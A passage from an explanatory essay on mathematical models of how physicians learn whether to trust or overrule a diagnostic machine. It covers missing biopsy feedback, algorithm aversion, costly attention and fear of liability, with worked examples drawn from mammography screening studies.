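where 0.49, 0.09 and 0.42 are the probabilities of a correct flag, a false flag and no flag. The solution is about 0.318. As long as she follows the machine, her odds raised to the power −θ then stay the same on average from one case to the next. This quantity starts at 9^(−0.318), or 0.497, if her initial belief is 90%, and it must reach at least 1 for her belief to fall to 50%. The probability of that ever happening is therefore at most 49.7%. In other words, a supervisor who begins with 90% confidence in this inferior machine has a better than even chance of never overruling it at all. If she begins at 70%, the chance is still at least 24%. Her overall risk of ending up certain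 of the wrong answer is higher than these figures, since she can also lose confidence in the machine for a time and then regain it.

A supervisor in this position has no reason to suspect that anything is wrong, because her certainty rests on hundreds of biopsies, most of which agreed with the machine. An outsider who knew only that she was certain could not tell whether the machine was good, because at 70% prevalence the better machine would have convinced her too.

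### What this means for screening

Screening programmes examine people without symptoms, so far fewer than 20% of them have the disease. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women in the German breast screening programme, of whom 6.2 per 1,000 received a cancer diagnosis. That rate is well below the critical 33%, but the 33% applies to a machine that raises a false alarm for one healthy patient in ten. Machines used in screening raise false alarms less often, which lowers the critical prevalence.

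*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* provides more realistic numbers. It compared Google's mammography system with the first radiologist to read each case in five screening services of Britain's National Health Service. The system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the radiologist, and a specificity of 94.3%, against 95.2%. The detection rates imply about 17 cancers per 1,000 women, including those found during 39 months of follow-up.

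Suppose this system is the better machine and, purely for illustration, that a worse one would have a sensitivity of 35% and a specificity of 93%. With an action threshold of 8%, these figures satisfy the model's assumptions. A correct flag now adds 0.44 to the radiologist's log odds that the machine is the better one, and a false flag subtracts only 0.21. The first critical prevalence drops to 4.7%, which is still nearly three times the actual prevalence. Among 1,000 women, about 9 correct flags would add 4.1 and 56 false ones would subtract 11.5. A radiologist who learned only from the women she recalled would therefore hesitate about the system forever, even though it finds almost a quarter more cancers than she does.

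This conclusion, however, depends on how the two types of machine differ. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women. Sensitivity was 80.5% when radiologists had AI support and 73.8% when they did not, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial compared two ways of organising radiologists' work, not two machines, but suppose that a better and a worse machine also differed only in sensitivity. False alarms would then be equally likely with either machine, so they would not change the supervisor's belief that hers was the better one, while every correct flag would strengthen it. Both critical prevalences would be zero. Once she followed the machine, she would become ever more certain that it was better, whichever type she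 had and however rare the disease was. Low prevalence therefore leads to hesitation, and so can protect against adopting a bad machine, only if false alarms help to tell the machines apart.

The German study also shows which cases radiologists learn from in practice. If a radiologist found nothing suspicious in a mammogram that the study's software rated highly suspicious, the software showed an alert prompting a second look. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077. After conferring with colleagues, they asked 541 of the women in the accepted cases to come back for further tests, and 204 turned out to have cancers that a radiologist had at first missed. The other 337 were false alarms, so 38% of the verified alerts were correct. This record would lower a radiologist's belief in the software with the weights of the running example, where the break-even point is 81%, but raise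 it with those of the British illustration, where the break-even point is 32%.

The software looked better when the disagreement went the other way. Radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms it had marked as normal, and 20 of them had cancer, so the software was right about 99% of these women. Many may have been easy cases, because the software marks a mammogram as normal only if it classifies it as clearly unsuspicious. But further tests could confirm these results only because the radiologists had overruled the software and recalled the women.

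Real screening helps the supervisor in a way the model does not, because a missed cancer is often found later as an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers and colleagues counted 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. If the radiologist who read the mammogram learned of the later diagnosis and what the machine had recommended, she would gradually see the missing rows of the table. But the news would arrive up to two years late, and a difference of about 0.2 cases per 1,000 women is far too small for one radiologist to notice.

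### Alternation that looks like teamwork

Human–AI complementarity means that a joint system surpasses what either the human or the machine can do alone (*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, 2026). A supervisor who never decides whether the machine is better looks like part of such a team, because she keeps following it for some patients and overruling it for others. De Véricourt and Gurkan present this as a new explanation for complementarity, in which people may go on combining their own judgement with a machine's because they can't find out which is better.

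The running example shows how well this works. Since the supervisor's log odds always return to the middle, their rises and falls must balance in the long run. If f is the share of patients she sees while following the machine, then f × 0.0427 = (1 − f) × 0.0372, so f is about 47%. She decides alone for the other 53%. For every 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have cancer, the results are:

| Who decides | Missed cancers | Needless biopsies |
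|---|---|---|
| Better machine alone | 20 | 80 |
| Supervisor alone | 40 | 160 |
| Supervisor who alternates | 31 | 123 |

On both counts, alternating is better than ignoring the machine but worse than always obeying it. The supervisor overrules the machine for about 14% of her patients, and the machine is right in 69% of these disagreements. Her interventions depend on whether her belief is above or below 50% that week, not on which patients she is good at judging. A hospital that observed this pattern might still mistake it for a sensible division of labour in which she steps in where her expertise is needed.

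Teamwork produces a real gain only if the human and the machine fail on different patients. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that if the machine's errors are negatively correlated with the human's, a decision maker can construct strategies guaranteed to improve her expected results, even though she is unsure how good the machine's information is. Such a strategy uses both signals for the same patient, whereas the alternating supervisor in the running example uses only one at a time.

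A machine can also complement the supervisor by making mainly one kind of error, and de Véricourt and Gurkan ask whether she can find out which kind. Suppose the machine is either sensitive, with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, or specific, with the two figures reversed. The sensitive type raises many false alarms, so she should order a biopsy only when both signals are positive. The specific type's positive signals are reliable, so she should order one when either signal is positive.

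Once the supervisor is fairly confident that the machine is the sensitive type, she biopsies only patients it has flagged. The sensitive type flags more of the sick than the specific type does (95% against 70%) and also more of the healthy (30% against 5%). Every biopsy therefore makes her more confident that she has the sensitive type, whether or not the biopsy finds cancer. If she has the specific type, she may become certain that it is the sensitive one, and with these numbers she will if prevalence is below about 13%. She then dismisses every flag that her own reading doesn't support, even though such a flag from the specific type would justify a biopsy.

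## What does distrust of the machine change?

The supervisor described so far misjudges the machine only because some biopsy results are missing. Real supervisors may also distrust the machine itself, and de Véricourt and Gurkan extend their model to see how this affects the learning failures. A distrustful supervisor may give her own reading too much weight when she decides, or give the machine's errors too much weight when she revises her belief in it.

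### Too much weight on her own reading

In this version, the supervisor no longer combines the two signals with Bayes' rule. She works out one probability of disease from her own reading alone and another from the machine's recommendation alone, and then takes a weighted average:

λ × P(disease | her reading) + (1 − λ) × P(disease | machine's signal, b).

Here λ is the weight she puts on her own reading and b is her belief in the machine. She acts if the average is at or above her action threshold. After a biopsy, she revises b in the usual way.

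Some evidence suggests that people do combine advice like this. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which appears in the same journal issue as de Véricourt and Gurkan's paper, summarises three experiments on demand prediction by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025). Participants tended to take a constant weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

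In Lemma 2, de Véricourt and Gurkan work out the weights under which the supervisor still follows a machine she knows to be better and overrules one she knows to be worse. Suppose prevalence and the action threshold are both 50%, and she suspects cancer but the machine gives the all-clear. Her suspicion alone implies an 80% probability of cancer. The all-clear alone implies 10% from the better machine and 30% from the worse one.

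- To give way to the better machine, she needs 0.8λ + 0.1(1 − λ) < 0.5, so λ must be below 0.57.
- To overrule the worse machine, she needs 0.8λ + 0.3(1 − λ) ≥ 0.5, so λ must be at least 0.40.

When only the machine's signal is positive, the limits are the same, because everything is symmetrical at 50%.

The long-run results are the same as without distrust for any weight strictly between the limits (Theorem 5). The weight only changes how confident the supervisor must be in the machine before she follows it. With a weight of 55% on her own reading, she follows it once her belief exceeds 83%, instead of 50%. If the machine is better and her belief starts at 50%, she reaches 83% after about 30 patients on average. Above that level, she makes the same decisions as an unbiased supervisor who trusts the machine, so she also sees the same evidence.

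Outside the limits, her decisions no longer depend on her belief. With a weight above 57%, she always goes by her own reading. She still learns from her biopsies which machine she has, as any supervisor who decides alone does, but she doesn't use this knowledge. Among 1,000 patients, half of them with cancer, she misses 100 cancers and orders 100 needless biopsies, whereas the better machine would have made 50 errors of each kind. With a weight below 40%, she follows the machine even after becoming certain that it is worse than she is.

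At a prevalence and threshold of 20%, no weight satisfies both conditions, because a positive signal moves a low probability much further than a negative one. Her suspicion raises the probability of disease from 20% to 50%, while a negative reading lowers it only to 6%. Under Bayes' rule the two signals are equally strong evidence, since one multiplies the odds by four and the other divides them by four, but averaging the probabilities gives the positive signal more influence. With equal weights, her suspicion and the better machine's all-clear average to 26%. If she sees nothing and the worse machine flags the patient, the average is 21%. Both averages exceed the threshold, so she orders the biopsy after any positive signal, whatever she believes about the machine.

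The next table shows what follows if the machine is in fact better.

| Weight on her own reading | When she acts | Her belief in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 26% | On every flag and nothing else | Wrongly certain that the machine is worse |
| 26% to 37% | On every flag, and on her own suspicion if her belief is low enough | Wrongly certain that it is worse |
| 37% to 54% | On any positive signal | Wrongly certain that it is worse |
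| 54% to 78% | On every suspicion of her own, and on other flags if her belief is high enough | Never settles |
| Above 78% | On her own suspicion alone | Correctly certain that it is better |

The supervisor who relies least on the machine ends up with the most accurate opinion of it. At the other end, a supervisor with a weight below 26% obeys a machine that she has come to regard as inferior. It would be odd to call that distrust, although it would count as distrust in a survey of her opinions.

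The gap at 20% also depends on the action threshold. If the threshold rises to 25%, weights between 38% and 47% satisfy both conditions, so Theorem 5 applies again. With a better machine, the supervisor then hesitates forever, as she would without the bias.

### Too much weight on the machine's errors

A supervisor may combine the signals correctly but give the machine's mistakes too much weight. De Véricourt and Gurkan model this by multiplying the change in her log odds by a factor μ ≥ 1 whenever a biopsy shows that the machine was wrong. Correct recommendations count as before. A false alarm that would otherwise lower her belief from 50% to 25% lowers it to 10% when μ is 2 and to under 4% when μ is 3.

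Theorem 6 gives the long-run results in terms of three critical factors. At each of them, the drift is zero in one particular situation: μ_H when she decides alone and has the better machine, μ_B when she follows the better machine, and μ_W when she follows the worse one. For the two cases in which she follows it, setting the drift to zero gives

μ_B = [p / (1 − p)] × [m₁ / (1 − n₁)] × log(m₁/m₀) / log[(1 − n₀)/(1 − n₁)],

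μ_W = [p / (1 − p)] × [m₀ / (1 − n₀)] × log(m₁/m₀) / log[(1 − n₀)/(1 − n₁)].

Here p is again the prevalence, m is the machine's sensitivity and n is its specificity. In the running example, μ_B is 2.06 times the odds of disease and μ_W is 0.53 times those odds.

The remaining factor, μ_H, is 2.06 at every prevalence. When she decides alone, the better machine is right about nine of every ten patients she biopsies. Nine correct recommendations add 2.26 to her log odds and one error subtracts 1.10, so the error outweighs the nine successes if she counts it more than 2.06 times. A machine that is right 90% of the time then looks worse to her with every batch of patients.

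| Prevalence and threshold | Factor on errors | If the machine is better | If the machine is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Up to 2.06 | Never settles | Learns the truth |
| 20% | Above 2.06 | Wrongly rejects it | Learns the truth |
| 50% | Below 2.06 | Learns the truth | Learns the truth |
| 50% | Above 2.06 | Wrongly rejects it | Learns the truth |
| 70% | Below 1.25 | Learns the truth | Becomes certain, possibly of the wrong answer |
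| 70% | 1.25 to 2.06 | Learns the truth | Learns the truth |
| 70% | 2.06 to 4.80 | Becomes certain, possibly of the wrong answer | Learns the truth |
| 70% | 4.80 or more | Wrongly rejects it | Learns the truth |

At 50% prevalence, distrust of the machine can only do harm. A supervisor who counts each error three times is certain to eventually reject a better machine.

At a prevalence of 70%, a little distrust helps the supervisor. If she gives each of the worse machine's false alarms a weight of at least 1.25, they make up for the missed cancers she never sees, and she always recognises that the machine is worse. With a weight of up to 2.06, she still recognises a better machine too. Within this range, her distrust offsets a bias in her evidence, so she learns more reliably than someone who weighs each result correctly. The range narrows as the disease becomes more common and disappears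 at a prevalence of about 79%. Above that, any weight large enough to rule out adopting a bad machine also puts her at risk of rejecting a good one.

At 20%, distrust does more damage than the table shows. The theorem puts every distrust factor up to 2.06 in the same class, because the supervisor's belief keeps crossing 50% for all of them. But the share of patients for whom she follows the better machine falls from about 47% without distrust to 18% with a factor of 1.5 and less than 2% with a factor of 2. A supervisor who counts errors twice is still undecided in the mathematical sense, but in practice the result is almost the same as rejecting the machine outright.

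### Algorithm aversion

Well before this model, psychologists had proposed that people judge machines' errors too harshly. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the phenomenon its name. In a long line of earlier research, simple statistical formulas had predicted better than human experts, by an average of 10% in a review of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. People often preferred the human forecast anyway, and there was little experimental evidence on why. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people forgive mistakes in themselves or other people that they would not forgive in an algorithm. For example, a driver who shrugs off her own choice of a slow route stops trusting a navigation system that makes the same choice.

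They ran five studies with 2,367 participants in the final samples. In the first, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done, using data from their applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Participants were randomly divided into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the results, a third saw both, and the control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on all of the next ten students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a one-dollar bonus.

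The model outperformed the humans in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human. Pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation, because the result was the same in the fourth study, where the human alternative was another, anonymous participant.

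Missing feedback can't explain it either, because the participants who saw the model's forecasts learned the true outcome every time. They had none of the gaps in evidence that mislead the supervisor. This is the best reason to think that something besides verification bias leads people to reject good algorithms.

Dietvorst and colleagues' results don't show that the participants had a large μ. They compared reactions to a machine's error with reactions to the same error by a human, whereas the factor in Theorem 6 compares the reaction to a machine's error with the one Bayes' rule prescribes. A supervisor can react more strongly to the machine's errors than to a human's and still follow Bayes' rule. In the basic model, she may halve her belief in the machine after it raises a false alarm, yet keep the same opinion of herself after raising one of her own. An observer would record a strong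 asymmetry against the machine, but it arises because she already knows how good she is and is still learning how good the machine is. A radiologist with 20 years of practice who uses month-old software is in much the same position.

The asymmetry may also be reversed, with people reacting more strongly to their own mistakes than to an algorithm's. Lin, Kim and Tong (2026), in the working paper *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, examined 221,000 insulin dosing decisions by patients who could use an algorithm's recommendation or choose a dose themselves. Contrary to the account above, patients increased their use of the algorithm more after their own mistakes than they reduced it after the algorithm's.

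Lin and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment to reconcile the two findings, and it reproduced both. The asymmetry favoured humans in one-shot decisions, as it had in 2015, but favoured the algorithm in repeated decisions. They conclude that feedback on performance is not a fundamental cause of algorithm aversion and may increase the use of algorithms when people deal with them repeatedly.

A physician who supervises a diagnostic machine decides case after case, so in this respect she is more like the insulin patients than the business-school participants, who made one choice for ten rounds. But someone with diabetes can measure her blood sugar after any dose, whoever chose it, so she can discover her own mistakes as readily as the algorithm's. The physician finds out about her needless biopsies, but seldom about the cancers that she and the machine both missed. If discovering their own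 mistakes drives people towards an algorithm, this will influence the physician less than it did the patients.

The wider evidence doesn't support a general aversion either. MIT Sloan's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025), which announced a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, reports that people often prefer human decisions even when AI performs better, but readily use AI to forecast stock trends.

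Some people may also reject an algorithm that they judge correctly. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes research in which people pass over a superior algorithm in the hope of a perfect answer, because each further increase in the size of an error matters less to them. They can prefer a human who is sometimes exactly right and sometimes far off to an algorithm that is always slightly wrong. Neither λ nor μ represents this preference. It also matters less for a biopsy, where a recommendation is either right or wrong.

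### Telling distrust from rational doubt

A hospital usually sees only that its physicians overrule the machine. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, de Véricourt and Gurkan's work suggests that prolonged uncertainty is a sign of a better machine and persistent overriding is a sign of a worse one. That inference is sound if the physicians are unbiased. But if they count each error more than 2.06 times, they will persistently override the better machine too, and every physician in a department could do so.

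Which recommendations supervisors reject also reveals little about whether they are biased against the machine. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, a set of four studies of investment decisions, found that people's acceptance of AI advice depended on its content. Experts in the studies believed that AI could use explicit knowledge well but were less confident in its grasp of tacit knowledge. An unbiased supervisor can be just as selective, because when her belief lies between her two thresholds, she overrules the machine in only one direction.

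How sharply physicians turn away from the machine after an error does not by itself show whether they are biased, because Bayes' rule also prescribes a sharp reaction, and how sharp depends on what they expected. In the running example, the biased supervisor's factor of 2 raises the weight of one error from 4.4 successes to 8.7. But suppose an unbiased supervisor expects a good machine to be right 97% of the time and a poor one 76%, rather than 90% and 70%. She also gives one error the weight of 8.7 successes, and after every biopsy she revises her belief by the same amount as the biased supervisor. Someone has oversold the machine to her, and a more honest description of its accuracy would correct the problem. Because the two supervisors react identically, telling them apart requires asking them beforehand how often they expect a good machine to be wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues asked some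 of their participants how the model had performed compared with their expectations, but only after they had made their choice.

Asking supervisors for their current belief in the machine would help separate the two biases in the model. At 50% prevalence, someone who puts too much weight on her own reading will eventually say, correctly, that the machine is better, but will keep overruling it. Someone who counts errors too heavily will say that the machine is worse.

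It would also help to know how accurate the supervisor thinks she is, which the model takes as given. A supervisor who is right 80% of the time but believes she is right 95% of the time will overrule a machine that she correctly considers 90% accurate, even though she does not distrust it. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024) in which the share of managers who delegated to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50% once they received feedback on their own performance.

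The most direct test is to supply the missing feedback. A hospital could follow up the patients whom physicians send home, or let physicians practise with the machine on old cases whose outcomes are known. De Véricourt and Gurkan show in their appendix that an unbiased supervisor who sees the true state in every case always learns which machine she has. If physicians start following a better machine once they see all the outcomes, missing feedback was at least part of the problem, but if they still reject it, there must be another cause.

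This test detects only strong distrust. With full feedback, the better machine is again right in nine cases out of ten, so a supervisor comes to accept it as long as she counts each of its errors as fewer than 2.06 errors. A supervisor who counts each error as 1.5 would pass, even though at 20% prevalence and without the extra feedback she follows the machine for only 18% of her patients instead of 47%.

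Comparing clinics could provide similar evidence without new data on the patients sent home. In the running example, missing feedback keeps an unbiased supervisor from adopting a better machine only if fewer than about a third of her patients have the disease. At a clinic where half the patients have it, unbiased physicians should learn from experience that the machine is better. If they steadily overrule a machine that other evidence has shown to be better, distrust or overconfidence is a more likely explanation than missing feedback.

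Physicians could also behave this way simply because they see many flags. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) includes a formal model of decision makers who respond less to an algorithm as they see more positive predictions from it, whether or not they ever learn the outcomes. In a busy clinic where half the patients are ill, the machine flags about half of all patients. Ruling out this explanation would require checking whether physicians start to ignore flags only after a run of false alarms or after any long run of flags, including correct ones.

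## What if effort, blame or liability also shapes the decision?

In the models so far, the supervisor cared only about the patient. Reading a scan took her no effort, and a mistake was equally bad whatever the machine had recommended. Real physicians are short of time, and they may have to explain a missed cancer to a hospital or a court. Economists and management scientists have modeled each of these pressures. Their models assume the supervisor already knows how accurate the machine is, so uncertainty about its accuracy can't explain any odd behavior.

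### When attention is costly

In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) let the supervisor decide how hard to look at each case. Looking harder takes effort but makes her more accurate, so her sensitivity and specificity are no longer fixed, as they were in the learning model. Economists call this approach rational inattention, because a person who can't attend to everything chooses sensibly what to ignore.

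The model measures effort with entropy, a quantity from information theory that describes how uncertain someone is. For a probability of disease q, it is

h(q) = −q × log q − (1 − q) × log(1 − q).

Entropy is zero when she is certain and highest, at 0.69, when q is 50%. The effort of looking at the scan equals the average reduction in entropy multiplied by a constant, κ, which is the effort required per unit of information. A hurried or tired physician has a high κ. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so both kinds of error are equally bad and her action threshold is 50%.

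She may look in any way she likes, for instance by searching mainly for signs that would rule cancer out. The best way turns out to have a simple form. She looks until her probability of disease has reached one of two values,

1 / (1 + e^(1/κ)) or e^(1/κ) / (1 + e^(1/κ)),

and then stops. With κ = 1, these are 27% and 73%. They depend only on the price of information, while the initial probability determines how often she ends up at each. A patient who starts at 30% ends at 27% about 93 times in 100 and at 73% the other 7 times. If the initial probability is already below 27% or above 73%, she doesn't look at all, and sends the patient home or orders the biopsy at once. Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds from 1980 had the same structure, with a test in the middle range. Here the test is her own attention.

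The machine answers part of the question without any effort from her. Its all-clear is always right, but its flag only raises the probability of disease. For example, the disease might require two features, only one of which the machine can check.

Suppose κ is 1, the initial probability is 30%, and a flag raises it to 60%. The machine must then flag half of all patients, since half of 60% is 30%.

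| | Without the machine | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 73% | 87% |
| Patients she biopsies | 6.7% | 36% |
| Needless biopsies, as a share of all patients | 1.8% | 9.6% |
| Missed cancers, as a share of all patients | 25% | 3.8% |
| Average cost of effort | 0.029 | 0.045 |

Without the machine, she hardly looks. She could be right about 70% of patients by sending everyone home, and a little effort raises this to 73%. She finds 49 of the 300 cancers among 1,000 patients. With the machine, she can ignore the 500 patients it clears. The other 500 have a 60% chance of disease, so she would often be wrong if she decided without looking. Her effort on each of them is 0.091, three times her effort per patient without the machine. Averaged over all 1,000 patients, her effort still rises by more than half.

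Needless biopsies rise fivefold, although the physician's judgement is no worse. She orders a biopsy when she is 73% sure, with or without the machine, so 27% of her biopsies are needless. But she now orders 358 biopsies per 1,000 patients instead of 67, so the number of needless ones rises from about 18 to 96. The machine has halved physicians' errors, but a hospital that monitored only needless biopsies might conclude that it had made them careless.

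Boyacı and colleagues prove that needless biopsies rise whenever the supervisor examines the case herself both without the machine and after a flag. If a flag convinces her to biopsy without doing so, needless biopsies rise only when the initial probability of disease is fairly low (below 47% if a flag raises it to 80%). At an initial probability of 30%, the machine would flag 375 of every 1,000 patients. She would biopsy all of them without examining their cases, 75 of them needlessly, and her effort would drop to zero.

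Effort rises only if the flagged cases are sufficiently harder than the average case was before the machine. In the worked example, this happens only when κ is between about 0.86 and 2.5. Below that range, attention is easier, so she was already studying every scan closely, and the all-clears save her more work than the flags add. With κ = 0.5, her effort cost falls from 0.123 to 0.077. Above the range, attention is harder, and she acts on every flag without looking. Hospitals may well buy such a machine to relieve hurried physicians, but when κ is within the range, it gives those physicians more work.

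Accuracy rises in every case because the curve of her accuracy against the initial probability of disease is convex, meaning that it bends upwards. Her accuracy falls from 100% to 73% as the probability goes from zero to 27%, stays flat while she is willing to look, and rises again from 73% onwards. The machine splits the patients into two groups whose average probability is the original one, and on a convex curve the average accuracy across the two groups is never below the accuracy at the original probability.

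This guarantee depends on the two errors being equally bad, which they rarely are in medicine. Boyacı and colleagues also give formulas for unequal stakes. Suppose a missed cancer does 1 unit of harm and a needless biopsy does a quarter of that, so the action threshold is 20%, and κ is again 1. She looks only if the initial probability is between 11% and 31%. If it is 10%, she sends all 1,000 patients home and is right about 900 of them. Now suppose a machine clears two thirds of these patients and flags the rest, who have a 30% chance of disease. She biopsies 316 of the 333 flagged patients, finds 98 of the 100 cancers and orders 218 needless biopsies. Her accuracy drops from 90% to 78%, but she has done far better, because the 100 missed cancers were as bad as 400 needless biopsies and her new errors are as bad as 226. Information that takes her no effort to get can never reduce the value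 of her decisions to her, net of effort.

The supervisor also fully trusts every all-clear. An appendix relaxes this assumption by letting each machine signal move her probability only part of the way. With equal stakes, accuracy still never falls, but missed cancers can now rise as well. A supervisor who starts at a 75% probability of cancer biopsies everyone and misses no cancers. A weak all-clear may lower her probability into the range where she starts looking, and she then sends some patients home, including some who have cancer.

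The supervisor in this model has nothing to learn, because she knows from the start how reliable each signal is. This assumption matters most for the patients the machine clears. In the learning model, the supervisor who decided alone found out that all-clears were correct by ordering a biopsy when she suspected cancer despite the all-clear. A supervisor who saves effort never looks at those patients, so she never suspects cancer in them and would have little chance of noticing if the all-clears were occasionally wrong.

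*Beyond the Black Box*, a later model of limited attention, allows for an imperfect machine whose explanations affect how good the supervisor believes it is. Slight explanations leave her accuracy and her reliance on the machine unchanged but save her some effort. Fuller ones make her more accurate, because she follows fewer bad recommendations, though she also rejects more good ones. They can also increase her workload when she is pressed for time, the task is complex and she doubts the machine, which is when a hospital would most want to offer an explanation.

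### When an error against the machine costs more

When a physician misses a cancer and sends the patient home, the mistake looks worse to everybody who reviews the file if the machine had flagged that patient. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this difference in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, the hospital, or whoever designs the machine, cares only about the patient. The supervisor also cares about the patient, but she suffers an additional loss if she overrules the machine and is wrong.

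In the earlier notation, H is the harm of a needless biopsy and B is the harm of a missed cancer. Let x be the additional loss from missing a cancer that the machine flagged, and y the additional loss from ordering a needless biopsy after an all-clear. Her action threshold, formerly H/(B + H), now depends on what the machine recommended:

after a flag: H / (H + B + x)

after an all-clear: (H + y) / (H + B + y).

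With B = 4 and H = 1, her ordinary threshold is 20%. If any error she makes by going against the machine counts double, so that x is 4 and y is 1, the threshold falls to 11% after a flag and rises to 33% after an all-clear. The recommendation therefore changes both her estimate of the probability of disease, as it should, and the threshold she compares that estimate with.

In the running example, the second effect can make the supervisor follow a machine she knows is worse than she is. If she sees nothing and the worse machine flags the patient, the probability of disease is 13%. An unworried supervisor sends this patient home, but one with a threshold of 11% orders the biopsy. If she suspects cancer and the worse machine gives the all-clear, the probability is 30%. Her threshold is now 33%, so she sends the patient home. She follows the machine whenever they disagree if errors made by overriding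 it count more than about 1.71 times as much as other errors.

McLaughlin and Spiess offer an institutional reason for the additional loss and a psychological one. A doctor accused of malpractice must show that she did not depart from accepted practice, and a departure from an algorithm's advice is likely to attract attention. An insurer may complain about an unnecessary test, but hardly anybody sues over one, so x is probably larger than y for most physicians. The psychological reason comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. People judge results against a reference point and give losses more weight than equal gains. If the reference point is the result of following the machine's recommendation, an error against the machine counts as a loss. Its weight then increases by a constant factor, and the model's x and y follow from that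 factor.

How much harm the additional loss does depends on what information the supervisor discards. In an example from McLaughlin and Spiess, the supervisor observes one number and the machine another. Each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the patient has the disease exactly when the two add up to at least 1. The supervisor's number therefore equals the probability of disease given what she alone knows. If she reads 0.3, for instance, the machine's number must be at least 0.7 for the patient to have the disease, which has a 30% chance. If a missed cancer counts as much as four needless biopsies, she biopsies everyone above 0.2 when deciding alone. Out of 100 patients, she misses 2 cancers and orders 32 needless biopsies, a total loss equivalent to 40 needless biopsies.

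Now the machine flags every patient whose number is above 0.5, and tells her nothing else. She lowers her own cut-off to 0.1 for flagged patients and raises it to 0.6 for the others, which halves the loss to 20. If she counts a missed cancer twice when the machine had flagged it, her cut-off for flagged patients falls further, to 0.056, and the loss rises to 20.5. This mild fear of blame does little harm here. But if she fears both kinds of blame so much that she always follows the machine's recommendation, the loss rises to 62.5, and her patients would be better off if she had no machine.

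When effort, blame or liability also shapes the supervisor's decision, a recommendation can be worse than none. This is impossible if she uses the recommendation only as information. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings a recommendation can be worse than none no matter how the designer chooses the recommendations.

The designer can respond by changing when the machine flags a patient. McLaughlin and Spiess show that, under some regularity conditions and for small additional losses, the machine should less often give the recommendation that supervisors are more afraid to go against. If supervisors fear missing flagged cancers, it should flag fewer patients. For the completely obedient supervisor in the example, the best cut-off is 0.2, the same one the machine would use if it decided alone. This cut-off reduces the loss from 62.5 to 40, which is the loss without a machine.

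Letting the machine give no recommendation for some patients helps more. Suppose it can flag a patient, clear a patient or give no recommendation, and nobody blames the supervisor for errors made when it gives none. The next table gives the loss per 100 patients, measured in needless biopsies, when the designer chooses the best cut-offs for each supervisor. "Extreme fear" means she never risks the error in question.

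| Supervisor | No machine | Flag or all-clear | Flag, all-clear or silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear of blame | 40 | 20 | 13 |
| Extreme fear of missing a flagged cancer | 40 | 22 | 14 |
| Extreme fear of any error against the machine | 40 | 40 | 20 |

A third message helps even the fearless supervisor, because it gives her more information about the machine's number. It also lets the fearful supervisor use her own reading again. In the last row, the best machine flags 40% of patients, clears 10% and makes no recommendation for the other half. It clears so few because the fearful supervisor follows every all-clear regardless of her own reading, and a missed cancer is the worse mistake.

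McLaughlin and Spiess find that withholding the machine's advice can help even when the advice is a risk score, though this is harder to justify because hiding a score destroys information. In their second example, both errors are equally bad and a physician treats any score above one half as a recommendation to test. A score just above one half is almost worthless as evidence, yet it lowers her threshold as much as a very high one does. If a missed disease counts double after such a score, she drops her own cut-off from 0.5 to 0.17. Withholding scores in a narrow band around one half removes that jump and loses little information. For a supervisor who did not fear blame, hiding scores would only do harm. In the model, the physician reads a withheld score as the average risk within the hidden band, so withholding it removes her fear of blame only if that average favours neither decision,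 as it does here because the average is exactly one half.

Both the remedy and the diagnosis assume that the supervisor ordinarily gives the right weight to each kind of error. If a physician generally orders too few biopsies, the fear of missing a flagged cancer may bring her closer to what the hospital wants. The model also includes penalties only for errors, but some hospitals might require a written justification for every override, including correct ones. McLaughlin and Spiess consider this variant, in which she may follow a recommendation she knows is wrong. If she dislikes the paperwork as much as the harm of one needless biopsy, that is enough to make her biopsy every flagged patient, even one she is certain is healthy.

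The supervisor and designer both know the joint distribution of the patient's state and the two signals, so neither learns anything about the machine in this model. But one can add the additional loss to de Véricourt and Gurkan's learning model. Suppose that, in the running example at 20% prevalence, the machine is the better one and the additional loss applies only to missing cancers it flagged. If these errors count 1.5 times as much, the supervisor follows the machine's flags whenever her belief that it is the better machine exceeds 14%, instead of 50%. She therefore verifies more flags, including more false alarms, and her belief hovers around 14%. If these errors count more than 1.71 times as much, she biopsies every flagged patient whatever she believes. Her belief then falls to zero, so she becomes certain that the machine is the worse one but still acts on all its flags.

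A worried hospital might make its physicians more accountable for overruling the machine. Under these assumptions, the physicians would then follow its recommendations but come to think poorly of it.

### When consulting the machine changes her liability

The supervisor in the previous models always receives the machine's recommendation. In practice, a physician may be able to choose whether to consult the machine, and if she does, its advice is on record. In *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, Dai and Singh ask when she will want that record.

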